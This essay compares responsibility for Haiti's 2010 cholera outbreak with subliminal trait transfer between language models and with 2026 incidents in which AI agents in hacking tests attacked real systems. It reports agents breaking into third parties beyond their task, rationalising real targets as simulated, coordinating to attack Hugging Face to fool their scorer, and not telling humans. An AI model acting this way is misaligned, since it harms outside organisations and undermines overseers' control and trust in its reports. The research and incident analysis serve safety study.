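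Several laboratories gave the panel genetic evidence that the Haitian samples were practically identical to one another, which suggested a single introduction, and that they closely resembled strains from South Asia. The panel had only partial data from Nepal. In August 2011 another group published a comparison of whole genomes, in which three samples from Nepal differed from three Haitian ones by only one or two base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Truthout's *In Haiti, Global Failures on a Cholera Epidemic* quotes a panel member who called this "irrefutable molecular evidence". That is a little too strong, because *Molecular tools in understanding the evolution of Vibrio cholerae* cites researchers who thought the strain had come from South Asia but not from Nepal. But anyone who holds this minority view has to explain how a South Asian strain reached a remote village beside a Nepalese camp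 within days of the battalion's arrival.

It is less certain whether any soldier was ill. Piarroux and colleagues believed that at least one was, because carriers without symptoms shed only about 1,000 bacteria per gram of stool. They calculated that contaminating the Artibonite for three hours at 100,000 bacteria per litre would take about 10¹⁴ bacteria, the amount in a cubic metre of diarrhoea from cholera patients. The camp's medical records, however, showed no severe diarrhoea. *Strategies to Prevent Cholera Introduction during International Personnel Deployments* (Lewnard, Antillón and colleagues, 2016) models how the river could have become so contaminated without a sick soldier. Low doses in the river first cause infections without symptoms, which multiply unnoticed until the contamination is heavy enough to make many people ill at once. In the model, a single infected soldier without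 symptoms leads to at least one case of illness among local people 82% of the time.

This affects what people in the camp could have known. Soldiers with severe diarrhoea would have been a warning to the camp's doctors, whereas a healthy carrier would have been as unaware as Mary Mallon was before 1907.

### An inquiry that blamed nobody

Ban Ki-moon, then the UN Secretary-General, appointed the panel of four experts to find the source. In May 2011 they concluded that human activity had contaminated the stream and that sanitation at the camp had not been good enough to prevent this. They also concluded that several conditions had combined to cause the outbreak, and that no person or group had caused it on purpose or was at fault.

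Two years later, the four wrote in *The Cholera Outbreak in Haiti* (Lantagne, Nair and colleagues, 2013) that people associated with the camp were "the most likely source". They gave three reasons for having blamed nobody in 2011: their evidence then was circumstantial; whoever brought the bacteria had done so by accident and should not be held personally responsible; and transmission of this kind was so unprecedented that the UN could not have predicted it.

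The first reason explains their caution in 2011 but was much weaker by 2013. The second is convincing about the soldiers. On Lewnard's main estimate, a given soldier had only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of arriving infected, and no one had offered the soldiers a test. But showing that no one introduced cholera deliberately does not rule out negligence. An accident can still be somebody's fault, as it was with the cook who never looked at the date on the meat.

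The panel also stressed that the outbreak depended on poor sanitation, weak health care and a population without immunity. Alston objects that this allowed the panel to find nobody at fault. The panel was right about the causes, because the same leak into a river that nobody drank from would have done little harm. But these conditions existed before the battalion arrived and the mission's staff could see them, so the mission had reason to take more care with sewage.

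### Knowledge spread over many people

Three facts together made the camp dangerous: some soldiers might be carrying cholera, sewage could reach the stream, and people drank from it. Different people were well placed to know each fact.

| People | What they were in a position to know | What they might not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Nepalese army doctors | Cholera was circulating in Kathmandu, and they had not tested healthy soldiers | Where the camp's sewage went |
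| Staff who maintained the camp | The pipes were poor and ran over a ditch that led to the stream | That the new soldiers came from an area with cholera |
| The waste contractor | The pit was open and close to a stream | Who was using the toilets |
| Mission headquarters | Which countries sent troops, and which contractor it had approved | The state of the pipes and the pit |
| Local residents | They drank from the stream, and the pit overflowed in heavy rain | How the soldiers had been screened |

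An organisation has no mind of its own, so saying that it "could have known" these facts means that its staff could have arranged for somebody to collect them and act on them. An organisation is negligent if it fails to make arrangements that a reasonable organisation doing the same work would make, even if nobody in the table knew everything. In this case, one official could have been assigned to compare disease reports from the countries that sent troops with sanitation reports from the camps.

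Blaming the organisation may sometimes amount to blaming a senior manager who should have created the job. The Supreme Court took a similar view of the president of Acme Markets, whose position gave him a duty to look for violations. But responsibility for an arrangement can be divided so finely that no one manager's omission is a gross failure. Staff also move on, and a contingent that leaves after six months takes what it has learned about a camp's pipes with it unless someone keeps records. The organisation remains, and it can pay compensation and change its procedures even if no individual deserves punishment.

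The division of knowledge among different people is also only a partial excuse. The people who ran the camp did not need to know about cholera in Kathmandu to see that sewage should not run into a stream where villagers drew water, since typhoid and other infections spread the same way. If somebody saw the leaking pipes and had the authority to fix them, that person may have been negligent in the ordinary sense, and the panel's statement that no individual was at fault goes further than its evidence. Piarroux and colleagues report that the sanitary defects at the camp had been corrected by October 31, so at least some repairs were possible within weeks.

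### What precautions would have cost

The panel recommended that peacekeepers from countries with cholera take antibiotics before travelling or be tested for silent infection, and that troops going to emergencies take antibiotics, a vaccine or both. Lewnard and colleagues estimated what effect such measures would have had if applied to the 454 soldiers. They fitted a model of transmission to the first weeks of the epidemic and used it to compare how often local people fell ill with and without each measure. The last column of the table is the purchase price of each measure per person, multiplied by 454.

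| Precaution | Reduction in the chance of a local case | Cost per soldier | Cost for the battalion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test at departure | 82% | $2.54 | About $1,150 |
| One dose of a standard antibiotic at departure | 50% | $0.03 to $0.40 | $14 to $182 |
| Three-day course starting a week before departure | 91% | $0.24 to $0.48 | $109 to $218 |
| Two doses of the cheaper vaccine | Up to 61% | $3.70 | About $1,680 |
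| Early antibiotics and vaccine | 98% | $3.94 to $4.18 | About $1,790 to $1,900 |

These prices leave out staff, transport and storage. The test would have wrongly flagged about 33 of the 454 soldiers, and manufacturers had not proved that it worked in people without symptoms. Some cholera strains resist antibiotics, and soldiers on leave may forget their pills. Even if the drugs had worked only half as well as in earlier trials, starting them a week early would have cut the risk by about 70%.

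Before departure, the estimated chance that any of the 454 would arrive infected was 2.9%, and the chance of a local case was 2.3%, which early antibiotics would have reduced to 0.2%. If a local case always led to an epidemic as deadly as the real one, the drugs would have prevented an average of about 190 deaths (0.021 × 9,145) for roughly $200. Many introductions would have done less harm, but even if this estimate is a hundred times too high, the drugs would have been a very cheap precaution.

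### Whether the UN could have foreseen it

Lantagne and colleagues support their claim that the epidemic was unforeseeable with a 2010 brief in which the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) judged a cholera outbreak in Haiti "extremely unlikely". This is good evidence for the defence, because UN planners could hardly be expected to know more about cholera than the CDC. Haiti also had no recent history of the disease, and the panel's members called the introduction of cholera by relief workers "a novel thought".

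In its brief, the CDC reasoned that an outbreak required both serious failures of sanitation and the presence of cholera, and that Haiti had only the first. It thought travellers were unlikely to bring cholera because most were relief workers from countries where it wasn't endemic. It also assumed that any who did bring it would probably have proper sanitation, which would contain the bacteria. Neither assumption held for a battalion that had trained in Kathmandu and was moving into a camp with leaking pipes. An official who had read the brief and knew these two facts would have had grounds for concern. Researchers already knew that people could carry cholera without symptoms, and Piarroux and colleagues cite work on this from 1972.

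The 2.9% estimate partly supports the defence, since even a well-informed planner would have expected this battalion to arrive uninfected. But the chance could have been as high as 15% if cholera was more common where the soldiers spent their leave than the national average suggests. The UN also deploys troops often. If each deployment had a 2.3% chance of causing a local case, 50 similar deployments to places as vulnerable as Haiti would have a 69% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.977⁵⁰). Headquarters can see the whole series of deployments, while a soldier makes only one or two, so it can reasonably be expected to guard against a risk that an individual soldier could ignore.

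As with John and the treadmill, the answer also depends on whether the UN had to foresee this particular kind of harm or only some harm. Few people in 2010 would have predicted a national cholera epidemic, so the failure to screen soldiers looks like a modest lapse. But illness from sewage in drinking water was easy to predict, and some people the panel interviewed recalled an official typhoid warning elsewhere in the valley in early October. The defence therefore has some force against the charge of inadequate screening but very little against that of inadequate sanitation.

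### What the UN did afterwards

After the panel reported, nobody at UN headquarters could call the danger unimaginable. A UN spokesperson said the report contained no conclusive evidence linking the outbreak to the peacekeepers, and UN News (2011) reported that Ban had expressed sympathy for the victims. According to *Extracting Accountability*, the UN's legal office told officials not to discuss responsibility publicly. Alston describes officials writing that cholera had "emerged", or dismissing questions about responsibility as a "blame game".

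Ignorance is harder to excuse when people have avoided finding out. Almost four years after the spill, internal auditors still rated the mission's system for managing waste "unsatisfactory", their term for critical or pervasive deficiencies. The UN also decided against the panel's recommended measures for screening and treating troops before departure, partly because it was unsure how well the measures worked. That uncertainty was a reason to pay for trials, especially as more than 75,000 of its peacekeepers in 2015 came from countries with endemic cholera.

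In November 2011 lawyers for 5,000 victims filed a claim with the UN, asking for a national water and sanitation system, compensation and an apology. In February 2013 the UN called the claim "not receivable", a decision Lantagne and colleagues attribute to the UN's diplomatic immunity. American courts later upheld that immunity. Without asking the UN to give it up, Alston argued that immunity from lawsuits does not cancel the duty to compensate people for harm, and that the UN had to offer victims its own procedure because no court would hear them. He called its refusal "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating".

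A draft of his report leaked in August 2016. The Secretary-General acknowledged "moral responsibility" only after the leak, according to CGLJ's *UN Pledges Assistance to Haiti Cholera Victims, Avoids Legal Responsibility* (2016). *Cholera in the Time of MINUSTAH* recounts that a formal apology followed in December, with a $400 million plan for assistance. The $400 million was a target for a trust fund, to which the UN asked its member states to contribute voluntarily. Families who received nothing had no court in which to complain. Three years later, Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy* called the plan "fundamentally inadequate". UN human rights experts quoted in the clinic's *Clinic Complaint Prompts UN Experts to Urge Justice for Haiti Cholera Epidemic* blamed many of the plan's shortcomings on the decision to accept moral but not legal responsibility.

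## Traits passed unnoticed from one language model to another

The army doctors in Kathmandu looked for signs of illness, so a soldier who carried cholera but felt well would have passed. Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar problem with training data. They can remove everything harmful from a dataset and still train a model that gives harmful answers, if another model with that tendency generated the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

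A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how it responds to text. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example changes the parameters slightly and makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to pass abilities from one generation of models to the next and to make small, cheap models from large ones.

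### From a love of owls to a list of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that users don't normally see, telling it that it loved cats and thought about them all the time.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
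3. They threw out every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these examples without showing it the teacher's system prompt.
5. They asked the student about its preferences in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In the best-known version of the original experiment, the teacher favoured owls. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that the student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control. The title of that news article quotes a student from a more worrying version, in which the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers its developers would not want. Cloud and colleagues had filtered out numbers with negative associations, but the student still produced harmful answers,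 according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated both kinds of experiment with two models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each model expressed the trait. The last column gives the result when the team added a defence, described below, to the training.

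| Model | Trait | Before training | After training on the numbers | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen | Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen | Prefers cats | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen | Gives misaligned answers | 0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama | Prefers owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama | Prefers whales | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama | Gives misaligned answers | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

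Qwen changed a great deal, while Llama hardly changed except for owls. Runs of the same experiment also varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points for owls in Qwen and about 30 for whales. The rate of misaligned answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Training on any list of numbers might disturb a model's preferences, so these experiments need a control in which the teacher has no special trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran one with five models in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. Numbers from a neutral teacher raised the probability of naming the target animal by an average of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for numbers from a biased teacher. The 3.0-point average is much lower than Liu and colleagues' results for Qwen, partly because it covers the whole course of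 training and includes models that barely changed. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, became slightly less likely on average to name the target animals.

### Why the student needs the same starting model

Nature Asia reports that the original team found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues tested this by pairing Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma in every combination. Students preferred owls between 7% and 29% of the time when the teacher was the same model, but only 0.8% to 2.1% of the time when it was a different one. Misaligned answers also stayed below 1% when the models differed. The effect between different models was this weak even though the researchers had chosen, for each student, the quarter of the sequences that looked most likely to affect it.

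Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that share a starting point with their teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that a single small enough training step on anything the teacher produces must move such a student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about.

In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher and student share starting parameters w, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to w + d, where d is a small change. Let J be the table of how strongly each parameter affects the model's answers to the number prompts. The teacher's answers then differ from the starting model's by about Jd. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, changes each parameter in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the student's error. If the error is the squared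 difference between the two sets of answers, the student's parameters move by a small positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is the same multiple of dᵀJᵀJd, which equals the squared length of Jd. Because a square cannot be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the trait has changed the teacher's answers to the number prompts.

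An invented model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how training on numbers can pass on a liking for owls. The model's number output is 2*a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. The teacher and student both start with *a* and *b* at 0. Raising the teacher's *b* to 1 gives it a liking for owls and also changes its number output to 1. The student is then trained to output 1. Training raises *a* twice as fast as *b*, because *a* affects the number twice as strongly, and it stops at *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. The student was trained only on numbers, but it now has a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls.

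If the student is a different model, in which the liking for owls is a − 2b, its liking for owls does not change, because the same training adds 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.

The theorem guarantees the direction of a small step but does not predict how far a trait will spread in a real model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that language models acquired the trait when trained with Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, but not with plain gradient descent. Another group reported success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

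Blank and colleagues also looked for the trait inside the models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and training on the numbers the teacher writes shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the data no longer passed on the trait. When they added the shift to a teacher that had no instruction about cats, the data did pass it on. Reversing the shift in a student that already had the trait removed more than half of the effect, so something else probably contributes too.

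Different models represent a concept such as "cat" differently, which would explain why the shift rarely carries over between them. The shift also helps to explain why students don't learn to prefer some animals. For four animals, adding the shift directly never changed the model's stated favourite, and students never learned to prefer those four either.

The shared-model rule has at least one exception. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports transferring positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between different model families, with some caveats. It used ordinary-looking text instead of numbers. Such text can slightly favour a subject without mentioning it, and any model that understands the text might pick that up. Using a different student model is therefore not a complete protection, but this may not be the same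 effect as the one with numbers.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. The trait transferred most strongly when the additions were of intermediate size, and it did not transfer when the researchers trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they did the same with three models.

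The effect usually depended on the system prompt too. Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. It was then trained, with its standard system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Afterward, it named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

These results make accidental transfer less likely, but it still matters even if it is an artifact. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, and Nief and colleagues say it is common in commercial fine-tuning services. The original team found its most consistent effects through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. Tests can also mislead because the effect depends on prompts. Someone who tested the wolf-loving student without a system prompt would find little wrong, although its users might see the trait in half of its answers. Mary Mallon's private laboratory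 had a similar problem, because samples taken in the wrong weeks could all be negative.

Another limit, mentioned in Nature Asia's summary, is that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits. The experiments with misaligned teachers go beyond such preferences, but they measure harmful answers to questions and do not show that a student can inherit something as complicated as a long-term plan.

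*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary research note, describes an experiment that used no teacher model. Long and Paulo took lists of uniformly random numbers, estimated how learning to predict each number would affect a model's favourite animal, and excluded some of the numbers from training. This changed which animal the model named. The numbers that worked varied between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random starting points. The result suggests that someone who controls the selection of training data could deliberately install a preference without first building a model that has it.

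### Defences that do not rely on reading the data

Paraphrasing the training data does not always remove a hidden signal. When Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the prompts in a set of worked maths problems, student models still acquired the trait in many cases. Freezing some of the student's layers, so that training could not change them, only partly prevented the transfer and made the student worse at maths.

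The researchers' own method, liminal training, penalises the student for departing from its starting model, heavily at first and then less and less. In the number experiments, it reduced the average rise in the trait from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. In the maths experiments, where the teacher's explanations were meant to teach a useful skill, the rise fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the average gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. The loss in accuracy was uneven, and one Llama model lost about seven points of its gain. A penalty near the end of training worked less well than one at the start, because the student had already begun to acquire the trait.

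The last column of the table shows the results of Liu and colleagues' defence, which limits movement only in the direction of a particular trait. It barely lowered Qwen's accuracy on the number task, but it lowered Llama's by about four points in the animal experiments. Someone has to specify the trait in advance, so the method does little against a trait that nobody suspects.

Egan and colleagues try to find unsuspected traits by having one teacher generate several kinds of data, such as computer code and conversation, and fine-tuning a separate copy of the same model on each. Changes related to skill should vary from copy to copy because the tasks require different skills, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy in nearly the same way. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance, a measure of how much the copies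 differ.

Suppose three copies of a model change by 2, 6 and 10 units in a direction related to coding skill, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in a direction related to owls. The average change is 6 for coding and 1 for owls, but the variances are about 10.7 and 0.0067. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.56 for coding and 150 for owls, so the small, steady change stands out. The researchers can then exaggerate that change and see what the model starts talking about. In their tests, this revealed the hidden animal preferences, and removing the change suppressed them with almost no loss of performance.

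The method always finds some direction, even if there is no harmful trait, so a person still has to interpret it. It can also miss a trait that affects some kinds of data much more than others. Liminal training, an earlier defence, doesn't require knowing the trait, because it penalises any departure from the starting model. Egan and colleagues' claim that all earlier defences require this knowledge is therefore too strong. Their method's advantage is that it can show a developer what the trait was.

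### How far the comparison with disease holds

Filtering a dataset for harmful content is like screening travellers for fever, because both detect only visible signs. Isolating people with symptoms fails when θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, is high. In the number experiments, an extreme case, the filter removed everything except numbers and the student still acquired the trait. Testing the student after training is more like testing people who feel well, but the tester has to know which trait to look for and which prompt to use.

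The person who publishes the data may be an unaware carrier, much like a healthy soldier from Kathmandu. The publisher can read every line and find nothing wrong. Before 2025 they had no good reason to suspect a list of numbers, just as Mallon had no reason to suspect herself before 1907. The dataset is more like the contaminated river, since it can pass on the trait without having it.

The teacher is harder to classify, but the transfer can be a blind process whether or not language models have beliefs. The theorem does not require the teacher to try to send a message, and Blank and colleagues produced the effect by adding a shift to the activations of a teacher that had received no instruction about cats. A critic could still say that the teacher in the cat experiment was trying to send one, because its system prompt told it to "imbue" its answers with its love of cats.

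As in Haiti, different people may each know only part of what would reveal the danger. The publisher knows which model produced the data, and the developer who downloads them knows which model they will train. Unless the publisher names the source model, the developer cannot tell whether the teacher and student share a starting model. Labelling the data would take almost no effort, and it would help developers follow the advice in Hughes's article to check where training data come from. Labels would also help with a form of contact tracing, because a developer who discovered a harmful trait could warn everyone who had used data from the same teacher.

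Subliminal learning differs from infection in how the trait spreads. A person can pass on COVID-19 just by breathing near someone, but a dataset doesn't change a model until somebody chooses a student model and trains it on the data. Subliminal learning also differs from attacks in which harmful instructions spread from one AI agent to another, because those instructions can work as soon as an agent reads them, without any training.

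Nobody has measured a reproduction number for subliminal learning, which would be the average number of models that acquire a trait from one model that has it. Suppose a model's outputs were used to train ten others, four of which shared its starting model, and the trait took hold in half of those four. The reproduction number would be 2. If only one of the ten shared its starting model, the same success rate would give 0.5, and the trait would tend to die out. In the experiments described here, researchers choose a teacher model and measure what happens to its students, so the results do not measure how often such training happens outside the laboratory.

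They also leave open whether a trait weakens as it passes along a chain. A virus multiplies inside each new host, so a person with a mild infection can make somebody else severely ill. In the two-parameter example, the student acquires only a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls, but its number output is 1, the same as the teacher's. A second student trained on the first one's numbers would therefore also end up with a fifth of the original teacher's liking, as would every student after it. Real models may behave differently, since a student rarely matches its teacher's outputs exactly, but there is no general reason to expect the trait to regain its strength at each step as an infection can.

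Stopping the spread also raises fewer moral difficulties than quarantine does. A developer who suspects a dataset can set it aside, return to the starting model and train again on something else. This may be expensive, but it confines no one, so the developer needs much weaker evidence to justify it than New York needed to confine Mallon. Some precautions, such as using a student with a different starting model or limiting how far the student departs from its starting model early in training, need no evidence about a particular dataset. They are like giving antibiotics to a whole battalion without finding out who is infected.

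## AI agents that entered real systems in 2026: what they knew

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can carry out a task in many steps instead of only answering a question. A language model can pick up a trait from a list of numbers without noticing, but these agents wrote out their reasoning as they broke in. Anthropic's agents mostly reasoned that their targets were part of an exercise. Many of OpenAI's agents reasoned that their target lay outside the task, but still attacked it.

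Both companies were testing how well their models could hack so they could choose suitable safeguards before release. To measure the models' full ability, they switched off some of the safeguards used in the customer versions.

### Told that it was a simulation

Anthropic gave its model Claude capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a machine and retrieving a hidden piece of information called the flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The exercises were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built them.

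After OpenAI announced its own incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic does not give the number of runs that led a model to a real system, so the chance that a model with an open connection will attack somebody cannot be calculated from these figures.

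The first review also missed a set of test sessions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says Anthropic found them in August and disclosed a fourth incident on September 9. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that the search had by then covered about 481 million transcripts, and that Irregular had built the exercises in all four incidents.

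| Model | Real-world effect | What its reasoning said about the target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version (one incident) | Took control of a third party's machine and viewed one person's details | It was part of the exercise | Carried on |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Reached a company's database, with several hundred rows of real data | It was real; in two runs, it was real but must be part of the exercise | Carried on |
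| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Carried on |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | It was simulated, and later, it was real | Stopped |

Early on, Mythos 5 nearly recognized that it was on the real internet. It wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It never reconsidered, and when real computers began to run the software, it assumed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a human tester would probably have realized, from the lengths the model went to, that the exercise had become real. It calls the model's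 conduct less than ideal whatever the model believed.

The internal research model made the same assumption for most of its run. Then it found that the system it had entered belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and ended the attack without anyone telling it to.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its assigned target. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried eight times to leave the exercise, failed, and only then looked for another way to finish. It mentioned the possibility that the new target belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning.

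In Anthropic's July disclosure, the newest of the three models was the only one that stopped. Anthropic says this fits a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents. The warning deserves more weight than the pattern, because each model faced a different exercise and different evidence, and the one that stopped had found the clearest sign that its target was real.

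### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent must break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible because the flaw does not allow a break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

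*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 initially isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one of them had improvised. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Some 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

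The impossible tasks seem to have started the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

Agents with impossible tasks wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They had already worked out what the correct answers were, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Many hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. An AI classifier sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

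- 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it;
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts;
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details;
- 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up;
- 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour;
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think learning how to fool the scorer mattered more, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Their classifier classified this as the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and getting solutions or earlier records as the main motive for about 30%, though they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

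On the morning of July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. After one of them confirmed that a way in worked, the share rose above 90%. That figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, some of which may have taken part only briefly. Agents that first found the board during the attack joined "very quickly", according to Wijk and colleagues, who give no average time. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "I need to urgently join the current team".

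Many agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra", one reasoned. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, which it considered a serious ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details. A third asked the board if it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and an agent that had helped start the attack vetoed this because it would manipulate a real person.

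No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so. One had found exposed login details and decided that reporting them was not its task.

### Limits of the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They estimate the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. This was too much to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

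The main finding about what the agents knew is one of the less certain, because the investigators examined only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that the attack was out of scope. They report that agents "often" said so, and they found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. Even if they had examined ten transcripts chosen at random and found such a statement in every one, as many as a quarter of all the agents could still have made no such statement, since ten in a row would then happen about one time in 18 (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). It is safer to say that many of the 700 agents recognised that they were out of bounds than that all of them did.

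OpenAI also shaped the inquiry. It agreed the questions and dates with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not question the experimental model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models, and they say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Even so, the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the company softened them much.

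### What it means for a system to know or intend something

So far this section has used "believed" and "wanted" as shorthand for what the agents wrote. Some researchers have tried to define such words by what a system does, without having to settle whether it has a mind.

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define belief roughly as follows: a system believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. By this definition, a daycare cook believes the meat is fresh if he serves it and would throw it away on learning that it was spoiled. The definition suggests testing for belief by changing the information and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

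Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), and Ward and colleagues developed a related one in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Under both definitions, an outcome was part of a system's reason for acting if the system would have had no reason to prefer the action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

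Suppose an agent values information about the scorer at 10 points, an attack costs it 1 point of effort, and the attack has a 30% chance of finding the information. Attacking is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent attacks. The definitions then treat three outcomes of the attack differently:

- **Getting the information.** If the agent had the same 30% chance whatever it did, doing nothing would be worth 3 points and attacking still only 2. It would not attack, so it intends to get the information.
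- **Entering the company's systems.** If the agent already had this access and could use it without effort, doing nothing further would again be worth 3 points. It intends the break-in too, as a means.
- **Exposing the company's private data.** If the data were going to leak anyway, attacking would still be worth 2 points and doing nothing 0. The agent would still attack, so it does not intend the leak.

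The agent may still foresee the leak without making it a purpose, just as the cook who wants to save money foresees that the children will get ill. The full definitions add conditions for agents with several aims, but the basic comparison is the same.

One objection to definitions like these is that they are too broad. A thermostat turns on the heating when its sensor registers cold and not when it registers warmth, so under these definitions it seems to believe that the room is cold. Defenders of the definitions can accept this and say that beliefs vary in complexity. A thermostat has one response to one reading, while the agents in ExploitGym combined facts from many sources and switched approaches when another looked more promising. A wiring diagram is enough to predict what a thermostat will do, but describing the agents by their aims helps to predict what they will do next.

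The test has a more serious problem when a system has information but does not act on it. If a cook would serve meat whether it was fresh or spoiled, changing the label does not change what he does, so the test cannot show whether he read it. He may know the meat is spoiled and not care. To find out, one has to look for another behaviour that depends on the information, such as whether he eats the meat himself.

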